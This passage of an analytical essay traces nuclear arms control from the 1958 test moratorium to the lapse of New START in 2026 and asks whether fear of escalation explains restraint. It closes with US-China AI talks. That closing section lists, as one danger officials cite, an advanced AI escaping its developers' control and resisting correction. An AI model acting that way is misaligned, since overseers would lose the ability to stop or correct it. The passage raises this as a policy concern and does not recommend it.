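| Short-range weapons, 1991 | Some withdrawals, but not storage or dismantling | Quickly for weapons in storage, not at all for destroyed ones |

### The testing moratorium and the 1964 cuts

In March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a series of nuclear tests, announced that it would stop and invited the Western powers to do the same. In August the United States and Britain offered to stop for a year from 31 October, when test-ban talks were to open, and they finished their own tests by then. The Soviet Union tested twice in early November and then stopped too, though none of the three had signed an agreement. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume but promised to give notice, and Khrushchev said he would not test unless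 the West did.

Khrushchev told his weapons scientists in July 1961, during the Berlin crisis, that nuclear tests would resume that autumn. Sakharov passed him a note of protest, and Khrushchev rebuked him in front of the others. The government announced the decision at the end of August and resumed testing on 1 September. More than 50 tests followed in about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion ever, of about 50 megatons. Khrushchev could cite French tests in the Sahara, which had begun in 1960, as a reason to resume, but the timing fits the Berlin crisis better.

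The United States tested underground two weeks later but needed almost eight months to prepare tests in the atmosphere. Kennedy said in March 1962 that he would never again offer a moratorium without inspections. His June 1963 promise was consistent with this because it covered only atmospheric tests, which aircraft could detect. One of the Joint Chiefs' conditions for accepting the treaty that followed was that the United States stay ready to resume atmospheric testing quickly.

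On 20 April 1964 Johnson and Khrushchev announced parallel cuts in the production of fissile material for bombs. Johnson promised to reduce plutonium production by 20 percent and uranium enrichment by 40 percent over four years. Khrushchev said he would stop building two large plutonium reactors and make substantially less enriched uranium. He called this a policy of mutual example. The United States had more material than it needed, so its cuts were a weak signal of good will. The Soviet Union started up another plutonium reactor in 1965, which didn't strictly break its promise, and there is little evidence that Khrushchev's pledge slowed production.

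### SALT II and the withdrawals of 1991

SALT II was a stricter test because keeping to it sometimes meant giving up working weapons. Reagan had called the treaty fatally flawed as a presidential candidate, but in May 1982 he said the United States would not undercut it as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. In June 1985 he ordered the Navy to dismantle a missile submarine so that a new one would not put the country over the limit of 1,200 launchers. The Soviet Union cut the missile sections out of older submarines as new ones entered service.

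By then the United States had accused Moscow of encrypting too much missile test data and of testing a second new type of ICBM, the SS-25, when the treaty allowed only one. Soviet officials said the SS-25 was a modified older missile. In May 1986 Reagan announced that the treaty would no longer govern American decisions, and in November the United States exceeded the treaty's limit of 1,320 by deploying one more bomber with cruise missiles. The Soviet government said it would keep to the treaty for the time being. It had no urgent need to respond, since one more bomber made little military difference.

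The withdrawals of 1991 were much larger. On 27 September President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads, remove short-range nuclear weapons from its ships and take its bombers off alert. He asked the Soviet Union to do the same. Gorbachev announced similar measures eight days later, whereas START I had taken nine years to negotiate. Yeltsin added further measures in January 1992.

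Bush and Gorbachev had a new reason to hurry. Hard-line officials had tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August, the Soviet republics were breaking away, and thousands of small nuclear weapons were spread among them. Bush worried more that somebody would steal or seize a weapon than that Moscow would use one. Gorbachev shared that worry, so the episode is poor evidence that fear of escalation can restrain confident enemies.

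Because the pledges provided for no inspections, nobody outside Russia knows how fully it carried them out. American officials complained as early as 2004 that Russia had not kept all its promises, and the weapons in question still concern American officials. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno called Russia's lead in short-range nuclear weapons an "intolerable disadvantage".

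Gorbachev also stopped nuclear testing in August 1985, invited Reagan to join him and extended the moratorium several times. The United States kept testing, partly because it wanted to develop new warheads, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987. Osgood's method offered no way to deal with a rival that saw little benefit in stopping.

### The end of the ABM and INF treaties

President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001 that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, and the withdrawal took effect in June 2002. He said that Russia was no longer an enemy and that the treaty prevented the United States from defending itself against missiles from terrorists or "rogue states". North Korea had fired a long-range rocket over Japan in 1998, and Congress had voted in 1999 to deploy a national missile defense as soon as the technology allowed.

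President Vladimir Putin called the withdrawal a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. Russia then abandoned START II, a treaty that would have banned MIRVs on ICBMs but had never entered into force. In March 2018 Putin presented several new nuclear weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile and an underwater drone, and described them as an answer to American missile defenses. That explanation suited him, but McNamara had predicted that an enemy would respond to missile defenses by building more offensive weapons.

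The INF Treaty ended in mutual accusations. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a prohibited range, later identified as the 9M729. Russia first denied that the missile existed, then said its range was just under the 500-kilometer limit. Russia also complained that American missile defense launchers in Romania could fire cruise missiles. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so inspectors could not examine the evidence on either side. The United States left the treaty in August 2019.

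President Donald Trump also said he was leaving because China had never joined. Most of China's missiles had ranges the treaty banned, and American commanders wanted similar missiles in Asia. Putin offered not to be the first to deploy such missiles, but Russia dropped that pledge in August 2025, citing American deployments in Europe and Asia.

### The end of New START

New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, Putin's conditions for returning were that the United States stop supporting Ukraine and that arms control talks include Britain and France. Russia stopped sending the data and notices the treaty required,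 and the United States did the same in response.

Both governments said they would keep to the numerical limits. The State Department found that Russia had not exceeded them by a large amount, though it thought Russia might have gone slightly over the warhead limit during 2024. The Federation of American Scientists points out that the department reached this conclusion without inspectors. US intelligence therefore still provided some check on Russia.

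In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the limits for another year after the treaty ended. Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally replied. When the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, Trump called it a "badly negotiated deal" (Breaking Defense, 2026) and asked for a modernized one. The next day DiNanno told diplomats that a treaty with only one nuclear rival was "simply inappropriate in 2026", according to RFE/RL. China's ambassador for disarmament answered that the two largest nuclear powers had to make cuts first.

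### What Washington and Moscow still observed in December 2026

With no treaty in force, the two governments have given different accounts of whether they still keep to the old limits. American and Russian officials discussed a six-month informal understanding in Abu Dhabi, and a Kremlin spokesman confirmed this. But RFE/RL's *New START* reports that Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw said on 17 February that he knew of no such agreement and that the United States was "no longer bound" by the limits. Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov had told the Russian parliament on 11 February that Russia would respect the limits as long as the United States did.

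Later statements from Moscow were cooler. In July, Russia's envoy in Geneva said Washington was not yet talking openly about adding warheads but was ready to use its reserves (Mamrov, *Гатилов*, Russian state television, 2026). In November, Russia's military alliance issued a declaration regretting that nobody had put Putin's offer into practice (Sputnik, *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START*, 2026). On 5 December, Lavrov doubted that reviving the old agreements would be useful (Kommersant, *Лавров усомнился в пользе возврата к прежним ядерным договорённостям с США*, 2026). He said Russia had to consider the British and French arsenals and French plans for a European nuclear deterrent.

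Neither government appears to have announced an increase. In late October, Balzer (2026) was still urging the Trump administration to put more warheads on American missiles in *A Note on Uploading Nuclear Warheads*, which suggests that the administration had not publicly decided to do so. Both forces are most likely near the old limits, out of caution and because changes take time, without a commitment that either side could accuse the other of breaking.

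Either could move above the limits with weapons it already has. The Federation of American Scientists gives these estimates of what each could add:

| | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | Up to 400 warheads | About 400 warheads |
| Submarine missiles | 400 to 500 warheads | 200 to 300 warheads |
| Bombers | Up to 800 weapons | Hundreds of weapons |

American crews could load the bombers within days or weeks, while the submarines would have to return to port in turn over many months. The federation suggests that a new agreement might have to do without inspectors and set limits on things that satellites can count, as SALT I did in 1972.

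The accident rules are in better condition. Russia's Foreign Ministry said in June 2026 that the hotlines with the United States were working and that both sides were keeping to several formal agreements on strategic stability (Moskva 24, *В МИД РФ заявили, что горячие линии между Россией и США продолжают*, 2026). In September the ministry said Russia still observed the testing moratorium that the Soviet Union began in 1990 (Moskva 24, *МИД заявил, что Россия продолжает соблюдать добровольный мораторий на ядерные испытания*, 2026). The American position on testing is looser. Yeaw accused China of a secret nuclear test in 2020 and said the United States would not hold itself to a strict ban on all nuclear explosions if its rivals did not.

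### Had the fear faded?

Fading fear is a good explanation for the end of the ABM Treaty. In 2001 hardly anyone in Washington expected a war with Russia, so leaving the treaty seemed to carry little risk. The later failures fit this explanation less well. In October 2022 President Joe Biden said the risk of nuclear "Armageddon" was the highest since the Cuban missile crisis, and four months later Putin suspended New START.

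Putin tried to use the danger as leverage by suspending the treaty. A government that thinks its enemy is the more frightened of the two may threaten a shared safeguard to win something else, as in the game of Chicken. Russian officials have said openly that they will no longer discuss nuclear weapons separately from the rest of the relationship. China took a similar position when it broke off nuclear talks over American arms sales to Taiwan. In the 1970s, SALT survived the Vietnam War and the October 1973 crisis because both governments were willing to keep it separate from their other disputes.

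China's growing arsenal created a different problem for limits between the United States and Russia. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that China has about 600 warheads and is making more. A limit that keeps the United States equal to Russia may look too low to American planners who think they might have to deter Russia and China at once. But if the United States builds enough to deter both, Russia has reason to build more as well. China's build-up helps explain why Washington let New START lapse, but it doesn't explain why Russia suspended the treaty.

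New weapons and domestic politics also contributed to the collapse. Trump wants a missile shield called Golden Dome, with interceptors in space, which the Federation of American Scientists considers incompatible with accepting mutual vulnerability. Republicans on the House Armed Services Committee had called Biden's extension of New START naive. Such critics thought a treaty with a government that cheats was worse than no treaty, so fearing Russia more gave them a reason to reject limits.

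American planning in 2026 suggests that officials who accept that they can't win a large nuclear war may still believe they could control a small one. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) describes a Pentagon review that would give the president more options for small nuclear strikes, much as Nixon and Kissinger had wanted. It would reportedly put less emphasis on destroying an enemy's long-range forces. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, said that neither the United States nor China could "absolutely dominate", because both have nuclear weapons.

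On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and China's Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and repeated that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks. Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first. According to Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), Trump told Fox News that morning that China would stop its build-up if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons. He said a country needed only about ten weapons, but that cutting so many would be "a hard thing" for him.

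## Whether fear of escalation explains the restraint

The leaders who met in Shenzhen in November 2026 agreed that a nuclear war must never be fought, but they did not limit any weapons. Reagan and Gorbachev had done the same in Geneva in 1985. Leaders can therefore share a fear of nuclear war without agreeing to limit their weapons. Historians and political scientists have proposed other reasons for the agreements of 1963 to 1991. Most of these reasons are compatible with fear, so evidence for one does not rule out the others, but they lead to different expectations about what leaders said in private and when they signed.

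| Explanation | What the record should show if it is right |
|---|---|
| Fear of escalation | Leaders discuss the danger of war when they decide to negotiate, agreements follow frightening events, and negotiators limit the most dangerous weapons first |
| Military advantage | Each side proposes limits that hurt the other more and protects the programs in which it leads |
| Domestic politics | Negotiating positions change with elections, public opinion and votes in the legislature |
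| Cost | Governments limit their most expensive programs, and do so when money is short |
| Political upheaval | Agreements follow changes of leadership or public unrest |

### Who wanted the ABM Treaty

*The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) distinguishes three aims of arms control, each based on a different idea of what causes wars. People who blame arms manufacturers and militaries want disarmament, which would weaken those groups. People who blame particular weapons want stability, so they try to limit weapons that reward whoever shoots first. People who blame aggressive governments want advantage, so they look for limits that hold back the aggressor more than its opponents. Fear of escalation is mainly a reason to seek stability.

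Maurer found supporters of all three aims behind the ABM Treaty. President Johnson, who was already paying for the Vietnam War and his domestic programs, wanted to avoid an expensive race in missile defenses. Nixon's defense secretary, Melvin Laird, and his deputy, David Packard, expected American electronics and computers to produce a far better defense than anything the Soviet Union could build. In March 1969 Laird proposed a system called Safeguard, with a dozen sites. The Senate split 50–50 on its first phase that August, and Vice President Spiro Agnew cast the deciding vote.

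The close vote persuaded Laird and Packard that Congress would not pay for twelve sites any time soon, so they began to favor a strict treaty that would limit the Soviet Union to the few sites the United States could get. Secretary of State Rogers and Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, also wanted strict limits, but their reason was that they thought missile defenses were dangerous. The two camps therefore supported similar proposals in April 1970.

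In the summer of 1970 the Senate seemed willing to pay for more defenses around missile silos, and Laird and Packard regretted the offer. The Pentagon asked for four American sites to one Soviet site. It then proposed thousands of small interceptors beside American silos, with the Soviet Union keeping only its Moscow system. Nixon and Kissinger decided that the Soviets would accept only equal numbers.

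Laird and Packard still got several terms they wanted. The United States could keep a working site, continue testing, research new kinds of defense, and withdraw if its "supreme interests" were at stake. Smith's side saw the treaty as a permanent limit on a dangerous technology, while the Pentagon saw it as a pause until American technology and politics were ready. In the 1980s, advocates of disarmament also came to support the treaty because they thought deep cuts in missiles were possible only if neither side had defenses. On Maurer's reading, the American withdrawal in 2002 was roughly what the treaty's supporters in the Pentagon had intended.

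Almost all this evidence is American, and Maurer acknowledges that the evidence on Soviet motives is limited and mixed. The American evidence shows that some Nixon administration officials wanted the treaty because they feared an unstable balance. They got it with the help of colleagues who wanted to win the competition later.

### What Nixon said on tape

Between 16 February and 31 May 1971, Nixon secretly recorded about 100 conversations in which he and his advisers discussed SALT. Garrity and Mahan's *Nixon and Arms Control* transcribes 32 of them. Kissinger had by then begun private talks with Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, without telling Rogers, Laird or Smith.

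The danger Nixon and Kissinger discussed was mostly falling behind the Soviet Union. Kissinger called the Soviet deployments "scary" and thought the heavy missiles might give Moscow a first-strike capability. He worried that Moscow would then have great psychological leverage over Nixon in a second term. Nixon expected American politics to turn sharply to the right if the Soviet Union seemed to be gaining superiority.

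Much of the talk was about political credit. Nixon often mentioned how much Kennedy had gained politically from the test ban, although he and Kissinger thought it had little military importance. He wanted to quiet critics such as Senator Edmund Muskie, a likely opponent in the 1972 election, and feared that Rogers and Smith would get the credit for an agreement. "In terms of our public relations, we can use something like this," he said in April, but he added that he would not do anything wrong for that reason.

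The tapes also show Nixon and Kissinger holding back agreements that could reduce the risk of accidental war, even though signing them would have meant giving up almost nothing. By May 1971 the negotiators were discussing the Accidents Measures Agreement and a better hotline, and the Soviet Union was willing to sign both separately from SALT. Nixon and Kissinger agreed to keep insisting that both belonged in the final SALT package. A week later Kissinger was ready to let the hotline agreement go ahead, but he wanted to save the accidents agreement for a summit. The two governments signed both in September. If Nixon had thought accidental war was a pressing danger, he would hardly have held back a safeguard against it to make a summit look better.

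The lack of talk about nuclear catastrophe is weaker evidence. Nixon had been appalled by the war plan in 1969, and two men who agree that a war would be a disaster don't need to keep saying so. Fear may have been why they negotiated at all, while their daily conversations dealt with what they still had to decide.

Nixon and Kissinger guessed at Soviet motives too. Nixon thought the Soviet military was resisting arms control, while civilian leaders wanted better relations with Washington because of economic trouble and their quarrel with China. Kissinger believed the United States could "whipsaw" Moscow and Beijing by improving relations with both. Neither man mentioned Soviet fear of war as the main source of American bargaining power, though Danilevich's account of Brezhnev's trembling hand suggests they underestimated that fear.

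### Presidents who acted against their own beliefs

*The Double Game* (2018), by the historian James Cameron, is evidence against the idea that private fear produced restraint. It suggests that the presidents who most doubted the value of nuclear superiority were, if anything, less ready to give it up. The book draws on records of conversations between Kennedy, Johnson and Nixon and their closest advisers, and Carnegie Endowment (2018) summarizes its argument as being about presidents who hid their real views behind strategic language. According to the bookseller Schweitzer Online's description, Kennedy and Johnson pushed ahead with missile defense because they feared the political consequences of scrapping it and abandoning superiority. Nixon gave up both the defense system and the American lead in missiles, against his own convictions, after opinion in Congress and among the public changed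 abruptly in 1969.

This is strong evidence that a president's private fear was not enough, but it doesn't rule out that fear among voters played a part. Residents of several American suburbs protested in 1968 and 1969 against plans to put nuclear-armed interceptors near their homes, and some scientists who advised Congress warned of a new arms race. But many senators objected mainly to the cost, or distrusted the Pentagon because of Vietnam.

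### The search for a usable advantage

In *The Revolution that Failed* (2020), the political scientist Brendan Green argues that American leaders of the 1970s did not believe the nuclear stalemate would last, so they used SALT to compete on better terms. The Soviet Union was building missiles quickly and Congress would not pay to match it. A limit on numbers moved the competition toward accuracy, MIRVs and submarine warfare, where the United States was ahead. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue more broadly in *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020) that a secure ability to retaliate is harder to build than most theorists assumed, and that an enemy with better sensors and more accurate weapons can take it away. In their view, governments that understand this keep looking for ways to destroy the other side's forces.

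SALT I's terms fit Green's argument well, since they froze launchers, where the Soviet Union was gaining, and left American MIRVs unrestricted. The Soviet proposal to ban MIRVs was just as self-serving.

Glaser, who discussed Green's book in *H-Diplo Roundtable XXIII-11* (Talmadge, Cunningham and Glaser, 2021), has long argued that neither superpower could have escaped retaliation, so much of their competition was a mistake. If he is right, the arms race is evidence of what officials wanted or feared, but not that either side could have gained a usable advantage. His objection matters less for explaining the treaties, since leaders act on what they believe. Green, and Lieber and Press, therefore give good reasons to doubt that the superpowers accepted mutual vulnerability as permanent, but much weaker reasons to doubt that leaders were afraid, since fear and war planning had coexisted all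 along.

### Cost and economic strain

Missile defense provides the strongest evidence that cost contributed to the restraint. A national system would have been very expensive and might not have worked, and both governments had other uses for the money. Agreeing not to build one saved each government the cost of both the system and the extra missiles it would have needed to overwhelm the other's defenses.

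The other agreements saved less money. SALT I allowed both sides to buy thousands of new warheads. The INF Treaty required the superpowers to destroy missiles they had already paid for, and they also had to pay for inspectors.

Economic trouble may still have made Soviet leaders more willing to settle their overall quarrel with Washington. Clary finds in *The politics of peace* that economic crises give leaders a reason to conciliate rivals, unless powerful people in their own government can block them. That exception could explain why Moscow made large concessions only after a decade of slowing economic growth. Brezhnev left military decisions to his defense minister, who had little interest in saving money on weapons, whereas Gorbachev overruled his generals. If so, the change of leader did as much to produce the concessions as the shortage of money.

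### Germany, China and the test ban

The 1963 test ban looks like the clearest product of fear, since it came ten months after the Cuban missile crisis. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, relates it more specifically to the possibility that West Germany would acquire nuclear weapons. Following the historian Marc Trachtenberg, he argues that Soviet pressure on West Berlin was partly a protest against that possibility. Rusk, Kennedy's secretary of state, observed that Moscow might consider a West German nuclear force a reason for war.

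By mid-1961 Kennedy was considering a trade in which Moscow would guarantee Western rights in Berlin and West Germany would renounce nuclear weapons. He was unwilling to force West Germany, an ally, to accept this. A ban on atmospheric tests was an indirect way to get the same result, because a country that signed would find it much harder to develop a bomb. In return, the Soviet Union would leave West Berlin alone, and American troops would stay in West Germany more or less permanently. McNamara told the Senate that the ban might even increase American superiority, since the United States was better at testing underground.

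Cameron extends this argument to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. China's first nuclear test, in October 1964, showed that a very poor country could build a bomb. A US government committee warned that if India and other countries followed, it would be unrealistic to expect Germany to abstain. In late 1966 the superpowers compromised. Washington abandoned a plan for a jointly manned NATO nuclear fleet, and Moscow stopped demanding an explicit ban on training allied crews to use American nuclear weapons in wartime.

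Both governments wanted to stay more powerful than other countries, and some of their allies resented the treaty for that reason. But Cameron describes arms control as part of a strategy to prevent war. He says the superpowers feared particular ways a war might start, such as a crisis over Germany or a regional conflict between new nuclear states. These specific fears are a more convincing explanation than a general horror of nuclear weapons, because they help explain which agreements the superpowers signed. Khrushchev's failure in Cuba still mattered, because it persuaded him that confrontation over Berlin was no longer useful.

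### Vaynman on political upheaval

None of this explains well why some agreements came when they did. Doubt about an enemy can make a monitored deal worth trying. Vaynman traces that doubt to unsettled politics in one of the two countries, such as a new leader or public unrest.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a deal is worth 3 to Washington if Moscow complies, −2 if Moscow cheats and inspectors catch it early, and −6 if Moscow cheats and there are no inspectors. If Washington thinks there is a 90 percent chance of cheating, even an inspected deal is worth −1.5 on average. If political change in Moscow lowers that chance to 50 percent, the inspected deal is worth +0.5, but a deal without inspectors is still worth −1.5. Vaynman calls this path to an agreement risking. She calls the other path hedging, in which states that used to rely on informal cooperation become less sure of each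 other and write a formal agreement with light monitoring.

Vaynman's collection of about 225 agreements includes demilitarized zones and postwar settlements imposed on losers. Her statistical models compare pairs of states, and she measures upheaval by changes of leaders and cabinets and by demonstrations, riots and strikes. Her 2014 dissertation, an earlier version of the study, used agreements from 1816 to 2007. She found that both leadership change and public unrest made an agreement more likely, after allowing for other causes. As she had predicted, the effect on monitoring depended on how the two states had got along before.

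The INF Treaty is Vaynman's main case. After Gorbachev took power in 1985, he replaced many senior officials, and Washington could not tell how far Soviet policy would change. In December 1986, Gorbachev's advisers noted that Reagan was weakened by the Iran–Contra scandal, over secret arms sales to Iran, and by Republican losses in that year's elections. Vaynman infers that they wondered whether he had become serious about restraint, although she says precise accounts are scarce.

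Other explanations fit the same treaty. ADST (2016), an archive of interviews with American diplomats, credits NATO's unity and Gorbachev's realization that having no such missiles anywhere was better than facing the Pershings. National Security Archive (2019) reports that Soviet leaders considered these missiles the most threatening because of their short flight times, and that the Soviet military supported the treaty for this reason. Soviet officers objected more to giving up their own shorter-range missiles, of which the Soviet Union destroyed 957 and the United States 169. *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* calls the agreement "hugely unequal" but says Moscow saw it as in the national interest.

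The dates help to separate these causes. The first Pershings arrived in West Germany in November 1983, and the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks. The short flight times were just as frightening then as in 1987, and NATO was already applying pressure, but by 1987 the leadership in Moscow had changed. Fear of the Pershings explains what Gorbachev wanted from the treaty, but Moscow was willing to concede so much for it because he had come to power.

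Upheaval fits other dates less well. Soviet leaders died in November 1982, February 1984 and March 1985, and only the last succession led to a major treaty. The test ban came without a new leader on either side. SALT I fits partly. Nixon and Kissinger thought the Soviet party congress of spring 1971 would decide who led the country and what it wanted from arms control, and they were encouraged when Brezhnev emerged from it stronger. But the United States was still wary of Soviet cheating, and it signed without inspectors because it had satellites. Leaders also change often, while arms control is rare, so upheaval can at most create an opportunity that governments must have other reasons to take.

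### The skeptics and their critics

Colin Gray, a British-American strategist, often said that arms control works best when countries need it least, because enemies can't agree on limits that matter and friendly countries have no use for them. In *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (2025), David Trachtenberg, a former Pentagon official, applies this to the Cold War. He argues that Americans wrongly took Soviet signatures as evidence of a shared belief in stability. By his account, the Soviets wanted to slow American technology in areas where they were behind, and they cheated when they could. He adds that they carried out their greatest buildup of large missiles after the ABM Treaty, which American officials had expected to discourage such a buildup.

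He is right about the buildup and several of the violations. The Soviet General Staff's plans to win a nuclear war also support his view that Moscow did not accept vulnerability as a principle. But the United States sought advantage in the same negotiations, as Laird's four-to-one proposal shows, so seeking advantage doesn't distinguish a cheating enemy from an ordinary rival. The Soviet Union also never built the national missile defense that the treaty forbade, and a state that keeps the most important limit can be worth bargaining with, whatever its leaders believe.

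Egel and Vaynman (2021) answer Gray's paradox in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*. They point out that states have signed agreements both in tense periods, as with the INF Treaty, and during détente, as with SALT I. They also note that Washington negotiated the INF Treaty while Soviet violations of earlier agreements were unresolved.

Their choice of the INF Treaty is debatable, because relations had improved a good deal between 1983 and 1987. SALT I may be a better example. Two weeks before the May 1972 Moscow summit, Nixon ordered the mining of harbors in North Vietnam, a Soviet ally, and Brezhnev received him anyway. Gray's saying is also hard to refute, since a skeptic can take any successful agreement as proof that relations were already good enough.

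Michael Krepon, who spent decades promoting arms control, gave a different reply in *Winning and Losing the Nuclear Peace* (2021). He thought deterrence was too dangerous by itself because it works by threats, and that arms control supplied the reassurance it lacked. Chatham House (2026) similarly argues that without agreements, uncertainty about the other side's forces makes accidental escalation in a crisis more likely. It also says Cold War agreements played a crucial part in preventing arms races, which is fair for missile defenses but not for warheads.

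### When fear was high and when governments signed

If fear alone produced agreements, more of them should have come in the most frightening years or soon afterward.

| Years | Signs of danger | Main nuclear agreements between the superpowers |
|---|---|---|
| 1954–60 | Malenkov's warning, rising American casualty estimates, the first Berlin ultimatum | None, but an informal testing moratorium from 1958 |
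| 1961–62 | The Berlin and Cuban crises | None, and the moratorium collapsed |
| 1963 | Fresh memories of Cuba | Hotline and test ban |
| 1964–68 | China's first test, but no crisis like Cuba | Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| 1969–73 | Better relations until the October 1973 war | SALT I, the ABM Treaty and three new accident rules |
| 1974–79 | Worsening relations | A limit on the size of underground tests, and SALT II |
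| 1980–84 | False alarms, the Korean airliner, Able Archer 83 | None on weapons, but a faster hotline |
| 1985–91 | Falling tension | INF Treaty, START I and several accident rules |

Fear was clearly not sufficient to produce restraint. Leaders in both capitals had frightening information about nuclear war by the mid-1950s, and they were in greater danger in 1961 and 1983 than in most of the years when they signed treaties. A delayed effect of fear could explain the agreements of 1963, if governments negotiate after a crisis rather than during it. But a delay is much less persuasive for the INF Treaty, which came four years after the 1983 war scare, and it hardly applies to SALT I. If the delay can be any length, the dates can no longer be used to test the explanation.

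It is harder to tell whether fear was necessary, because it was present throughout the nuclear rivalry after the mid-1950s. Other cases show that arms control doesn't require a fear of annihilation. The United States, Britain and Japan limited their battleships in 1922, before nuclear weapons existed. The United States and Russia signed another treaty on long-range warheads in 2002, when hardly anyone expected them to fight. Fear probably made restraint more valuable to both Cold War superpowers, as a larger joint gain does in Coe and Vaynman's model. Without it, they might still have agreed to some limits to save money or gain an advantage, but they would have had less reason to keep them when relations worsened.

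The hotline fits the fear explanation best. Kennedy and Khrushchev had just experienced the delays it was meant to reduce, and they agreed on it within eight months. It also cost little and gave neither side a military advantage. The naval rules also followed dangerous encounters, although captains wanted to protect their ships too. The test ban fits fairly well if the fear includes a war over Germany. The freeze on launchers in SALT I fits worst, because governments whose main aim was to prevent escalation should have limited MIRVs before almost anything else.

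## What the United States and China have said and agreed about the dangers of AI

Whether the United States and China have the kind of mutual recognition over AI that the superpowers reached over nuclear war depends on the danger. Officials in both countries talk about at least three:

- AI could make or distort decisions about nuclear weapons and other military force, and so start or widen a war.
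- Criminals, terrorists or other third parties could use AI for cyberattacks or to design biological weapons.
- Developers could lose control of an advanced AI system, which would then pursue aims nobody gave it while people could not stop or correct it.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

A meeting between President Biden and Xi Jinping in San Francisco in November 2023 led to the first official AI talks between the two countries. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the two governments also agreed there to resume some suspended military talks. Their AI delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, and both sides called the meeting constructive, according to *Mechanism offers platform for China, US to contribute to global AI regulation* (Xu and Yang, 2024).

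The two sides issued no joint statement and agreed on no projects. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes how the delegations differed. The American delegation, led by the White House and the State Department, complained about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese delegation, led by the Foreign Ministry's department for North America, objected to American restrictions on AI chips. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, think the make-up of the delegations was part of the problem and want each side to send both senior officials and technical experts.

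The two governments then held no official AI dialogue for more than two years. Trump and Xi discussed AI at three meetings in 2026, but the two sides described those meetings differently.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | No mention of AI in the White House fact sheet | The two governments would hold a dialogue on AI |
| Washington, September | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange by November, and a channel for incidents | An "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange in November, and a channel for incidents |
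| Shenzhen, November | Both leaders want humans involved in major military action | Xi called for closer coordination and for AI to stay under human control |

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the Beijing summit covered 200 Boeing aircraft and several years of farm purchases but did not mention AI. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman announced the AI dialogue on 19 May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). By then, Trump and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had mentioned "guardrails", or limits meant to keep AI safe, in interviews, and Bessent had said the two countries would start talking, but the White House had made no formal announcement. A fact sheet about trade deals could leave out AI for many reasons, but the American government was less eager than the Chinese one to advertise the talks.

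By September the two accounts nearly matched. *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (Xinhua, 2026) gives the Chinese text, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes it beside the American one. They differed mainly in what they called the technology. The White House reported that both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", or SI, but the Chinese government kept calling it AI. Researchers use "superintelligence" for a possible future AI that far exceeds people at almost everything, but the Trump administration uses it for AI in general, so the dialogue's title is not evidence that the two governments plan to discuss machines smarter than people.

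American officials proposed the incident channel when Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York shortly before the Washington summit. Each country would use it to notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody has explained which incidents are serious enough or what each side would have to tell the other. The published texts also do not name the offices that would answer. The 1988 American–Soviet agreement on missile launches was far more specific.

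Even a well-defined channel might be slow. The usual example is China's failure to answer calls during the balloon dispute of 2023. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), says this could happen again because nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leaders have settled on a response, which may take days. The two militaries also agreed in September to speed up work on a separate memorandum about crisis communication, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

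Nine days before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In Shenzhen, the leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship. As of early December, neither government appears to have published the results of a formal AI session or rules for the incident channel. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

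### Nuclear weapons and military force

The clearest agreement is about nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control" over the decision to use them at their last meeting, in Lima in November 2024. According to Geopolitechs, this was the first time the two countries' leaders had formally said so.

The promise was easy to make, since neither government is known to have wanted a machine to decide on nuclear war. It is also narrow, because a president could give the order personally but still depend on AI for the warning that an attack has begun, the estimate of its size and the list of possible responses. AsiaOne cites Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, who found signs that both countries were integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems even as they agreed on human control. In the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and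 1983, people avoided a mistake by comparing one source of warning with another. Human control would offer much less protection if the same faulty software processed every source.

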